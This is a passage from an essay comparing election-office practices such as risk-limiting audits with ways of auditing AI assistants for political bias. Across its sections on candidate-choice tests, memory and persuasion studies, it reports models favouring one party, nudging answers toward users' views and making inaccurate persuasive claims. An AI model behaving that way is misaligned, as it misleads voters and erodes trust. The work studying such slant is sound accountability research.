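Halving the lead quadruples the number of ballots to check. For Florida in 2000, the formula gives far more ballots than the state had, so in practice officials would have to count every ballot by hand. The figures are averages, so for roughly a 90% chance of finishing with the first batch, Ottoboni and colleagues suggest drawing two to four times the average number.

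The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots auditors need to examine. Lindeman and Stark calculate that, with a 10% risk limit, auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California by examining roughly 97 of the state's 13.7 million ballots. Close contests require fewer ballots if the machines record how they read each one, because auditors can compare individual ballots with those records. At the same risk limit, auditors checking a one-point lead this way need about 480 ballots, provided they find no errors, while ballot polling, which works without those records, would take about 46,000.

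Lindeman and Stark write that an audit "might be mere theater" unless officials can show that nobody added, removed or altered paper ballots. An audit also can't detect a badly designed ballot. In Palm Beach County in 2000, it would have confirmed the mistaken votes for Pat Buchanan as votes for him.

### Who watches, and who feels reassured

Election observers can deter fraud, but telling people that observers are present doesn't reliably raise trust. When Bush and Prather tested this with international monitors in Tunisia, Georgia and the United States, it didn't raise trust in any of the three countries. Positive reports from the monitors did raise trust modestly, compared with negative ones, in Tunisia and the United States, but there was no evidence of the same effect in Georgia. Bush and Prather's *Who's There?* argues from a large experiment in Tunisia that observers make an election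 more credible only if local people think they are unbiased and able to detect fraud.

In an experiment in *When Do Voters See Fraud?*, Kenyans and Malawians considered a result form more reliable if a party's agent had signed it. But Lauren Prather said in a UC San Diego podcast that Americans became less confident in elections when they heard about party poll watchers, and more confident when they heard about nonpartisan monitors. The difference may arise because an agent's signature suggests that the party accepted the count, while "party poll watcher" probably makes many Americans think of someone looking for a reason to reject it.

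Tours of election offices have produced some of the largest gains in trust. Maricopa County, Arizona, which was at the centre of false claims about the 2020 election, gives visitors a tour of about two hours through its ballot vault, counting room and warehouse. In *Can election facility tours increase trust in elections?*, Prather and Kousser surveyed visitors before and after the tour in 2024. The scores below are averages on a four-point scale.

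| Trust in elections in | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maricopa County | 3.09 | 3.53 | 3.95 | 4.00 |
| Arizona | 3.05 | 3.38 | 3.76 | 3.86 |
| The United States | 2.64 | 2.98 | 3.67 | 3.70 |

Democrats' confidence had little room to rise, so the party difference doesn't show that tours suit Republicans better. The study also had no comparison group, and the visitors had chosen to come. Only about 58 Republicans answered both surveys, and they finished minutes after meeting a friendly official. Stephen Richer, who ran the office at the time, reports in *Can Election Facility Tours Improve Voter Confidence?* that a larger set of 329 visitors gives almost the same results. He writes that the office gave tours to just over 1,000 people in 2024, in a county with about 2.5 million registered voters.

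Methods that reach more people have smaller effects. In a study by Gaudette, Hill and colleagues (2023), videos about election safeguards around the country raised trust in other states' elections by only 0.047 points on a four-point scale. *Surfacing Electoral Processes* describes three field experiments in which California election offices used print and email to show voters how elections work. Trust rose consistently, often most among voters with no party preference, and turnout usually rose too. These experiments are better evidence than most because they tested real messages from election offices, but the Houston campaign aimed at sceptical conservatives was also a real campaign, and it failed.

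Election audits reassure people less than their supporters hope. In a survey experiment with 2,000 Americans, Jaffe and colleagues told some people only that a Democrat had won a presidential election, and others that an audit had confirmed the result. The second group was no more confident. People who also learned the size of the discrepancy the audit found, either 0.02% or 1% of the vote, were slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, but the effect was barely distinguishable from chance. If the effect is real, perhaps reporting a specific error sounds more honest than giving a general assurance.

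People in the study then chose between pairs of audited elections that differed in several ways. Publishing the audit's results raised confidence more than any other feature, and withholding them lowered it most. People also preferred audits of 10% of the ballots to audits of 1%. This preference is a problem for risk-limiting audits, whose main advantage is that a tiny sample is often enough. In California, a sample of 97 ballots could be statistically sound confirmation of a result, but it probably wouldn't reassure voters much.

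Republicans and independents had more confidence in audits by outside contractors, while Democrats had less. Jaffe and colleagues link this to Republican-backed reviews of the 2020 election in Arizona and Wisconsin, so people in both parties were judging contractors with those reviews in mind.

Presenting audits clearly also seems to build trust. In *Election Transparency*, Case, Atkeson and colleagues (2026) showed Florida voters either a county's ordinary audit report or an interactive website with images of ballots. They conclude that seeing an audit can raise confidence and that the interactive format is promising. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* reports that simple graphics increased trust, but mainly trust in the place that held the audit.

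### When openness feeds suspicion

There is less evidence on live video of vote counting, and the best-known case went badly. In December 2020, Donald Trump's lawyers showed Georgia legislators part of a security video from State Farm Arena in Atlanta, in which election workers pulled containers of ballots from under a table late at night. The lawyers called this fraud. State investigators watched the whole recording, which showed that workers had put the ballots there earlier that evening, when they thought they were about to go home. But millions of people had seen the clip. Two of the workers, Ruby Freeman and her daughter Shaye Moss, received so many threats that Freeman left her home. A jury later ordered Rudy Giuliani, one of the lawyers, to pay them $148 million.

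Officials were right to keep the cameras on, since the full video cleared the workers. But a viewer who doesn't know the procedure can easily mistake ordinary work for cheating. The Carter Center (2023) advises offices that stream their counts to provide several camera angles, partly because workers often have their backs to the lens. Commentary explaining each step would presumably help too.

Letting outsiders request documents can cause different problems. In the summer of 2022, the businessman Mike Lindell urged supporters to ask for "cast vote records", the files in which machines store how they read each ballot. Many election offices received waves of near-identical requests while preparing for the midterms, often from people who couldn't say what the files were. Yet outsiders need these records to verify the more efficient kind of audit. An office that publishes them in a standard format,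 with a guide to reading them, can answer each request with a link.

Anyone who publishes ballot records has to protect voters' privacy first. If only one person at a polling place used a particular version of the ballot, a published record could reveal how they voted. In 2024 a Texas website published what it said was the ballot of the state Republican Party's chairman, and officials then let counties redact more information. Case and colleagues processed their ballot images to protect privacy before putting them online.

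Outside checks can also go wrong because of who does them. In 2021 Arizona's Republican-led Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a firm with no experience of election audits, to review Maricopa County's 2020 ballots. Its hand count found 99 more votes for Joe Biden and 261 fewer for Trump, but its report also listed supposed irregularities, almost all of which the county rejected, so each side could quote the part it liked. Shein and Brown (2021), in *Risk-Limiting Audits*, warn that an audit without trained staff and procedures fixed in advance may undermine an election.

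### What AI developers can open up

AI developers have mostly published their rules, which is the easiest kind of openness. A published system prompt is more directly about the product than general guidelines are, but readers have to take the developer's word that it is the one in use. It also doesn't show how training has shaped the model's behaviour.

Anyone can watch an assistant by asking it questions, but each user sees only their own conversations. Like the clip from Atlanta, a screenshot of one bad answer can be genuine and still mislead, because the person who posted it may have asked a hundred times and chosen the worst reply. A screenshot becomes useful when other people can reproduce the answer. In September 2024, users posted videos in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa declined to give reasons for voting for Trump but gave reasons for voting for Kamala Harris. Others got similar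 results, and Amazon called the discrepancy an error and fixed it.

Some developers also publish the questions they use to test for political slant. Outsiders can then repeat the test, much as Kenyans could redo the commission's addition. Repeating the test doesn't show whether the questions resemble what people ask. A developer can also train its model to do well on published questions, or do so by accident if the questions end up in the training text. Election auditors avoid this kind of problem by rolling the dice after officials have reported a result. Similarly, AI auditors could keep a large pool of questions private, wait until the developer names the version for testing, and then draw questions at random in public. They could publish those questions afterwards and use new ones next time.

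### What has no counterpart

A risk-limiting audit depends on a fixed set of paper ballots, most of which any two people would read the same way. An assistant leaves nothing comparable. Its conversations are private, and the developer holds the records. The same question can produce different answers on two runs, so there is no single answer to recount. The developer may also change the model or its instructions the day after an audit without telling anyone, whereas last year's election result doesn't change. A full hand count shows who won an election, but even auditors who had every conversation would have no way to establish the true slant of an answer about abortion. Graders can only judge it, and they will sometimes disagree.

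People who test AI assistants for bias can still put the burden of proof where election auditors do. A risk-limiting audit starts from the assumption that the reported winner didn't win, and it stops before a full hand count only if the sampled ballots are strong evidence against that assumption. AI testers often start by assuming that the assistant is fair, and conclude that it is if they find no statistically significant bias. Almost any assistant can pass that kind of test if the test is small enough.

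Suppose an auditor sends an assistant matching requests from the left and the right, and graders decide which side got better help. A perfectly even assistant would favour the left in half of the pairs where the graders see a difference. The auditor could assume that the true share is outside 45–55% unless the evidence shows otherwise, with at most a 5% risk of passing an assistant that is outside that range. A perfectly even assistant would then need about 1,100 pairs with a difference to have a 90% chance of passing. Narrowing the range to 48–52% raises that number to about 6,800. Each topic needs its own sample, just as auditing the presidential race does little to check the result of the race for sheriff.

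### What a credible outside check would need

Researchers need access to the product people use, including its search tools, memory and current system prompt, not just the model alone. Testing the product at scale usually requires automated accounts, which a company's terms of service may forbid. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", under which AI companies would promise not to suspend or sue people who test their systems in good faith. Such a promise seems necessary, because a company has the most reason to withdraw access when the findings are embarrassing. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site, saying that their data collection broke its privacy rules.

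The developer also shouldn't control which conversations the auditors see. Facebook admitted in 2021 that data it had given to outside researchers left out the users whose political leanings it couldn't detect, about half of its American users. It called this a mistake, and nobody has shown otherwise, but researchers had spent many months on work they could no longer rely on. Verified Voting's rule that the list of ballots must not come from the voting system is meant to prevent this kind of failure. Volunteers could share conversations with an assistant from their own accounts, which would give auditors a source that the developer doesn't control.

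Volunteers may differ from other users, so auditors would also want a random sample from the developer's logs. To protect privacy, they could run an agreed grading program inside the developer's systems and take away only totals. They would choose the random number used to draw the sample, and plant some test conversations to check that none were missing from the records. This would be slower and more expensive than a test through a programming interface, and no developer has a strong commercial reason to offer it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to share some data with approved researchers, which suggests that a law could require something similar.

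Auditors should tie each finding to a named version of the model and a date. The developer would need to tell auditors when it changes the model or its political instructions, and keep old versions available so that others can repeat the test. Auditors should run every question several times and publish all the answers. The experiments by Jaffe and colleagues suggest that publishing results also matters for trust, since people responded more to published results than to news that an audit had taken place.

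The choice of auditor will matter as much as the method. An audit won't reassure users who think Silicon Valley leans left if a university they distrust runs it, or other users if a Republican attorney general picked the auditor. Reviewers nominated by rival sides would help too, provided the developer can't cut off their funding. The auditors and the developer should also agree beforehand on what happens after a bad result. Election auditors who find weak evidence for the reported result have to keep counting, and the count can change the winner. An AI developer that fails an audit should at least have to investigate, publish its correction and be retested on new questions.

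## How neutral are AI assistants, and how do their users see them?

The leading AI assistants give people on the left and the right similar help with most political requests, and ChatGPT almost never tells anyone how to vote. Yet Americans who compared answers from 24 language models thought nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats. When researchers pressed two leading models to choose candidates, each sometimes refused, but nearly all the major-party candidates it named came from one party. These findings are compatible, because an assistant can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when the user lets it choose what to emphasize.

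### Paired prompts

Anthropic's main test works much like the email experiments on election officials. Testers send a model two requests on the same disputed topic from opposing political positions, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy, and compare the answers. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics and covers nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

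Another model grades the answers and produces three scores. The first, even-handedness, is the share of pairs in which both requests got equally good help, with similar depth, engagement and evidence. A pair would fail if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points. The second score is how often an answer acknowledges the opposing view, and the third is how often the model being tested refuses.

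In November 2025 Anthropic compared six models, all of which newer ones have since replaced.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

The last column matters because Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change the score. GPT-5 had no system prompt in this test, but ChatGPT's users get one, so 89% may be too low for the product people used. Llama's score depended heavily on the grader. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 and Claude disagreed about Llama more than about any other model. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.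 Claude failed such pairs, which seems right, since a user who asks for an argument and gets a remark about the issue's complexity has not had equal help.

The score for acknowledging the opposing view is harder to interpret. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. A higher score isn't always better, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want objections in it. Neutrality depends on whether a model acknowledges the opposing view equally often for both sides. A model that did so in 80% of conservative essays and 12% of liberal ones would also average 46%, although the even-handedness score should reveal a difference that large.

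Refusals were rare. Grok refused almost nothing, the two Claude models refused 3% and 5% of requests, and Llama refused 9%.

Anthropic's later scores are slightly higher. In April 2026 it reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October the company announced 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, which is run largely by AI models, checked five of Anthropic's pages and did not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or a margin of error for the new figure.

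The site also ran 36 pairs of its own. A grading model from the Chinese company Alibaba passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and one from Google passed each on 35. With so few pairs, a model that passes 34 could have a true pass rate as low as 82%. Repeating individual requests revealed more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of one email-writing request in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. A gap that wide would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, though this was a single request.

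### Two checks on a 95% score

A 95% score doesn't show which side the other 5% favours. In a test with 1,350 pairs, a model with that score fails on about 68. The score is the same whether those failures are split evenly between left and right or all favour the left, but the model has a consistent slant only in the second case. A model that scores 90% with evenly split failures is arguably more neutral between the parties than one that scores 95% and always fails in the same direction.

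Developers could easily report which side the failures favour. If each failure were equally likely to favour either side, a split at least as uneven as 43 to 25 would happen only about 4% of the time, so 68 failures are enough to reveal a strong lean. They are too few to reveal a weak one, and nine pairs per topic are too few to show which topics cause a lean.

Small differences between scores may also be luck. Suppose that two models have true rates p₁ and p₂, and that testers give each model its own random sample of pairs. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs each model needs is about

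n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| True rates | Pairs needed for each model |
|---|---|
| 95% and 96% | 6,700 |
| 95% and 97% | 1,500 |
| 95% and 99% | 280 |

A test with 1,350 pairs is therefore slightly too small to distinguish 95% from 97% reliably, and much too small to distinguish 95% from 96%. April's scores don't show that Sonnet 4.6 was fairer than Opus 4.7. Giving both models the same pairs, as Anthropic did in 2025, makes the comparison more precise. But it is less precise because the nine pairs on each topic aren't independent: a model that handles one abortion request badly will probably handle others badly too.

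The rise from 95% to 99% is too large to be due to chance unless the October test had very few questions. It could still overstate the improvement, because the later models' training data may have included the published questions.

### OpenAI's test of charged questions

OpenAI grades each answer separately against its list of five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own. Its test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal wording includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative wording includes the claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 scores each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The standard is so strict that even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate it don't score zero.

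In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderately biased on charged ones. The worst scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. When bias appeared, the model usually expressed a personal opinion, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's language. The models rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

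Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This comparison is more informative than an average because it shows which users are most likely to get a slanted answer. Presumably, an angry user on the left gets more agreement than an equally angry user on the right. The two sets of questions might not be equally charged, though, and there is no obvious way to measure how charged a question is.

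OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. For an assistant that gives a billion answers a day, 0.01% is 100,000.

The 0.01% bias figure is also a share of all answers, including recipes, essays and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. If ChatGPT's traffic were similar, 0.01% of all answers would equal about one in 575 political answers, or one in 50 election answers if all the biased answers were about elections. These are rough upper limits, since conversations aren't the same as answers and the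 two products have different users.

A rate this low also requires a grader that almost never flags harmless answers. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would report at least ten times the rate that OpenAI found. OpenAI presumably counted only answers clearly over some threshold, so the estimate is weak evidence about mild slant, such as giving one side's case an extra sentence.

The 500-question test leaves out web search, which is a serious gap for election questions. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who argue in Politico that chatbots cite partisan websites and present those sites' talking points as neutral summaries of the news. A model can summarise its sources faithfully and still give a slanted answer if the sources all come from one side.

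### When a model has to choose

In October 2026 the research and design studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races. The researchers asked three times per race, with web search on, and told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports the counts behind these figures.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
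| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Another candidate, or unclear | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) overstates the result in its title. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of the answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, but in 66% of all its answers. GPT chose the Democrat in 97% and 75%, respectively. Both models still strongly favored one party, and their choices didn't follow local opinion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

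Search may explain some of this. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action appeared for 23%. When the researchers turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. The researchers made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one made Grok refuse.

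The researchers used the interface that companies use to build products on these models. When they put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused, and OpenAI said the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair reply about ChatGPT, but a company that builds a voter guide on one of these models may not add the instructions that make the app refuse. Its users would get the one-sided choices.

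Few people ask an assistant to choose how they should vote. Such requests made up about 0.01% of the American conversations in Anthropic's October analysis. Voters know least about judicial races and ballot measures, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in these contests.

Role-play can also reveal a leaning. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 scenarios about subjects such as unions, free healthcare and sanctuary cities. The pressure increased over four stages until the model had to say what it would sacrifice. Three AI judges scored the answers from −100 (fully conservative) to +100 (fully liberal). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −8, which was compatible with zero.

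However, the judges also placed an answer written to be balanced about 16 points to the left. Measured from that answer, Claude leaned left by 9 points and Llama by 23, while Grok leaned right by 23. One balanced answer is a weak basis for a new zero point, but the result suggests that AI judges rate balanced text as somewhat liberal. The original scores should therefore not be taken at face value.

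### What readers see

The largest study of how users see AI models is Model Slant, by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymous answers to the same political question and asked them to judge the slant of each. This produced 180,126 judgements of 24 models on 30 topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that they considered Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. They thought one widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics.

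Anthropic's 2025 comparison also ranked Gemini first and GPT-5 second from bottom, which modestly supports both rankings. But the two studies test different abilities. Paired prompts usually ask for each side's case separately, and the grader checks whether the two answers are equally good. Many people instead ask an open question and let the model choose which considerations to mention. A model could pass nearly every paired test and still mention more liberal considerations than conservative ones when the user doesn't specify a side.

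An accurate answer can look slanted to someone who believes something false, so perceived slant doesn't prove error. The researchers reply that their topics mostly involved conflicts between values that facts can't resolve, and that members of both parties and independents all saw slant. Their reply is fairly persuasive, but many policy questions involve both values and facts. For example, a reader who thinks that voter identification laws stop millions of people from voting will consider an accurate summary of the recent evidence conservative.

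The hostile media effect is a weaker objection here than usual. It predicts that committed Democrats would think a neutral answer favoured the Republicans, but many judged the answers left-leaning. They may not have meant this as a criticism, though, since people can recognise that an answer is closer to their own party's position and also think it is right.

The study also tested the effect of telling the models to take a neutral stance. Their answers then expressed more ambivalence, readers considered them more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models in future. A short instruction can therefore change how an assistant appears, but it may not make the answers better, because ambivalence suits a question about abortion but not a settled one such as who won the 2020 election.

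These findings cover models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey with the assistants of late 2026. Developers have trained their models to be politically even-handed since the survey, so perceptions may have improved. A company that relies on the 2025 ranking, whether favorable or unfavorable, is relying on data about products that people have mostly stopped using. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls for continuous monitoring, and this survey is a good example of why it's needed.

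Users don't always see AI as slanted. For a preregistered experiment during the 2024 election, researchers built an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that, among 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, those who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. The guide's narrow purpose and single nonpartisan source probably helped. Participants rated it without seeing another model's answer next to it, so their ratings can't be compared directly with those in Model Slant.

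### Answers that depend on who is asking

None of these tests shows what an assistant tells someone who has used it for months. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains that ChatGPT infers its users' demographics and retains their opinions, so two people who type the same question can get different answers.

Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project tested this just before the 2026 midterms. It recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent political questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants had told the researchers their party, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without knowing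 which answers had used memory.

The researchers needed to ask twice in each setting because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. They measured the average gap between an answer with memory and one without, then subtracted the gap between two answers without memory. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and it was larger for news questions than for others.

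With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an answer with memory would be friendlier to the user's party than one without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory made no difference. A single reader would never notice a shift this small, but its direction matters more than its size. Answers move in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, so a test that averaged over all users could find no slant even while each side was getting answers slightly closer to what it already believed.

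The judges found endorsements in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so it doesn't show that memory caused them. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0, or neutral, without memory. With memory on, ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges rated the answer −3. For a Republican in Ohio who asked about prescription drug costs, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it.

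The slant came mainly from emphasis, since the audit found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources ChatGPT cited. Heseltine found a similar difference in what some election officials mentioned in their emails. OpenAI's Model Spec lets users override objectivity only with an explicit instruction, so even a small shift based on what ChatGPT has inferred departs from that rule.

The Princeton researchers describe these results as preliminary. The movement towards the user's party is significant only at the 5% level, and the 160 people who agreed to install an extension may not be typical. But the comparison may also understate personalisation, because turning memory off doesn't hide everything about the user.

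### Developers grading themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI used their own models, Claude and GPT-5, to grade those same models. Each company also wrote the questions, defined a good answer and trained its models towards that definition. An election office that audited its own count by its own standard would not persuade many people. Both companies also have reasons to want a good result. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* describes AI companies as on the defensive against accusations from the right that their models are biased against conservatives.

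Anthropic offered several checks in reply. On even-handedness, GPT-5's grades matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's for about 92% of individual pairs, and Claude Opus 4.1's matched Sonnet 4.5's for about 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. The overall scores that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the models had a correlation of 0.86. Anthropic also published the questions and grading instructions so anyone could repeat the test with a different grader.

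The graders' 92% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed nine pairs in ten at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The real graders' result is a little over half of the way from 82% to 100%, which is moderate agreement. The correlation is also hard to rely on, because there are only a handful of models and one, Llama 4, scored far below the rest.

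Two graders can also agree because they share a bias. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and all three PoliticsBench judges scored the balanced answer as left of centre. A constant lean would mostly cancel out in the Princeton study, whose judges compared answers with and without memory. It may not cancel out in a paired-prompt test, because a grader that rates liberal arguments as more convincing may score two equally good essays differently, or fail to flag a weak conservative one.

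Whether the lower agreement among human graders is a defect depends on why they disagreed. If some were careless, AI graders are an improvement. But if liberals and conservatives saw different faults in the same answers, a test of political fairness should record that disagreement, and replacing them with a more consistent grader hides it.

None of this suggests that the companies rigged their tests. Both published unfavorable results that they could easily have left out. Anthropic published a table in which two competitors scored higher than its own models, and OpenAI reported that liberal questions slanted its models' answers more than conservative ones did. The more likely problem is that an honest test leaves out conditions in which slant may appear. OpenAI excluded web search because separate systems find and select the sources, and Anthropic tested only single answers to short requests.

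Adding human graders from both parties would take little work. At a score of 95%, only about 68 of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs fail. In a few days, the graders could read all of those and a random sample of the pairs that passed, and record which side each answer favoured.

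## Where does the comparison between election offices and AI assistants fail?

The argument for copying election offices depends on four claims:

1. Election offices and AI assistants both serve people on rival political sides and need the trust of all of them.
2. Election offices have practices that help them treat those people fairly.
3. An assistant's political work is similar enough for the same practices to help.
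4. A widely used assistant should aim to be neutral between political sides.

Election offices and AI assistants clearly both serve political rivals. The claim about practices is stronger for some than for others: lotteries for ballot order and detailed rules for reading ballots have good evidence behind them, while formal independence seems to achieve little on its own. Nobody has shown which practices, if any, explain the fair results in American counties with partisan clerks. Developers therefore have reason to copy particular practices, but not to assume that everything an election office does works. The last two claims are more vulnerable, because the two jobs differ in important ways and some people think a neutral assistant is impossible or undesirable.

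### Policy and procedure

An election office administers a procedure. It can tell people how to vote on a tax measure and count their votes without saying whether the tax is a good idea. Professional codes forbid it to give that opinion, and voters lose very little as a result.

Election offices stay silent on the merits of political issues such as a tax, but people ask AI assistants about those issues directly. In the week of Claude conversations that Anthropic analysed before the 2026 midterms, fewer than one in ten political conversations were about elections or voting. An assistant that copied the election office's silence would refuse most of the political questions it gets. It can adopt only the narrower rule of not volunteering opinions.

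A county faces the same kinds of decision at every election, so legislators can write a rule for each, but an assistant has to decide what to emphasise in every new answer. This makes detailed rules about content harder to apply to assistants. Rules about how to treat people still apply well, because an assistant can put the same effort into requests from each side and randomise the order of arguments, whatever the subject.

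### No correct count and no court

In a recount, election officials try to find the correct number of valid votes for each candidate. Developers can likewise check an assistant's answers to settled questions against the evidence, but questions of value have no correct answer to check against. Graders from rival parties can judge whether an assistant's answer to such a question is fair, but not whether it is right.

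The law also treats the two differently. Legislation gives an election office its duties, and courts can enforce them, as Kenya's Supreme Court did when it annulled the 2017 presidential election. An American who thinks an assistant's answer on immigration is slanted generally can't challenge it in court. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', so a law requiring private assistants to be neutral might be unconstitutional. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which compares six assistants, describes their politics as a form of speech that whoever controls them can change without notice, with no external check on its content. An assistant's owner can still promise published rules, recusal and outside audits, but it can withdraw those promises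 unless a legislature or a large customer finds a lawful way to require these measures.

A dissatisfied user can easily switch assistants, but a voter in Palm Beach County can't take a confusing ballot to another county's office. This is a fair reason to ask less of any one developer than of an election authority. But switching protects users only if they notice the slant, which is hard when an assistant has left an argument out.

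### How persuasive are AI conversations?

Election offices record what voters have decided, but an AI assistant may talk to voters while they are still deciding. Several large experiments show that these conversations can change voters' minds.

In a 2025 article in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI models could change voters' preferences. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that more than 2,000 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that argued for one of them. The average shift was a couple of points. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris model. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and largest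 among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, perhaps because few of them had firm opinions about it. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country, so giving a model the same task for each side doesn't guarantee equally accurate arguments.

The biggest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Models told only to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained a month later. Giving models information about the user added less than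 half a point.

Two findings from the study are relevant to who controls an assistant. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the developer's later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, slightly more than the researchers would expect from using a hundred times as much computing power. More persuasive assistants also tended to be less accurate. When the newer version was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

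Models also persuade people more than experts do, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare, and let them choose the issues. The models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching, so the advantage seems to come from the amount of information. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The effects faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

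AI conversations can also change what people do. A model raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence per person out of a £1 bonus, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

### Persuasion in everyday use

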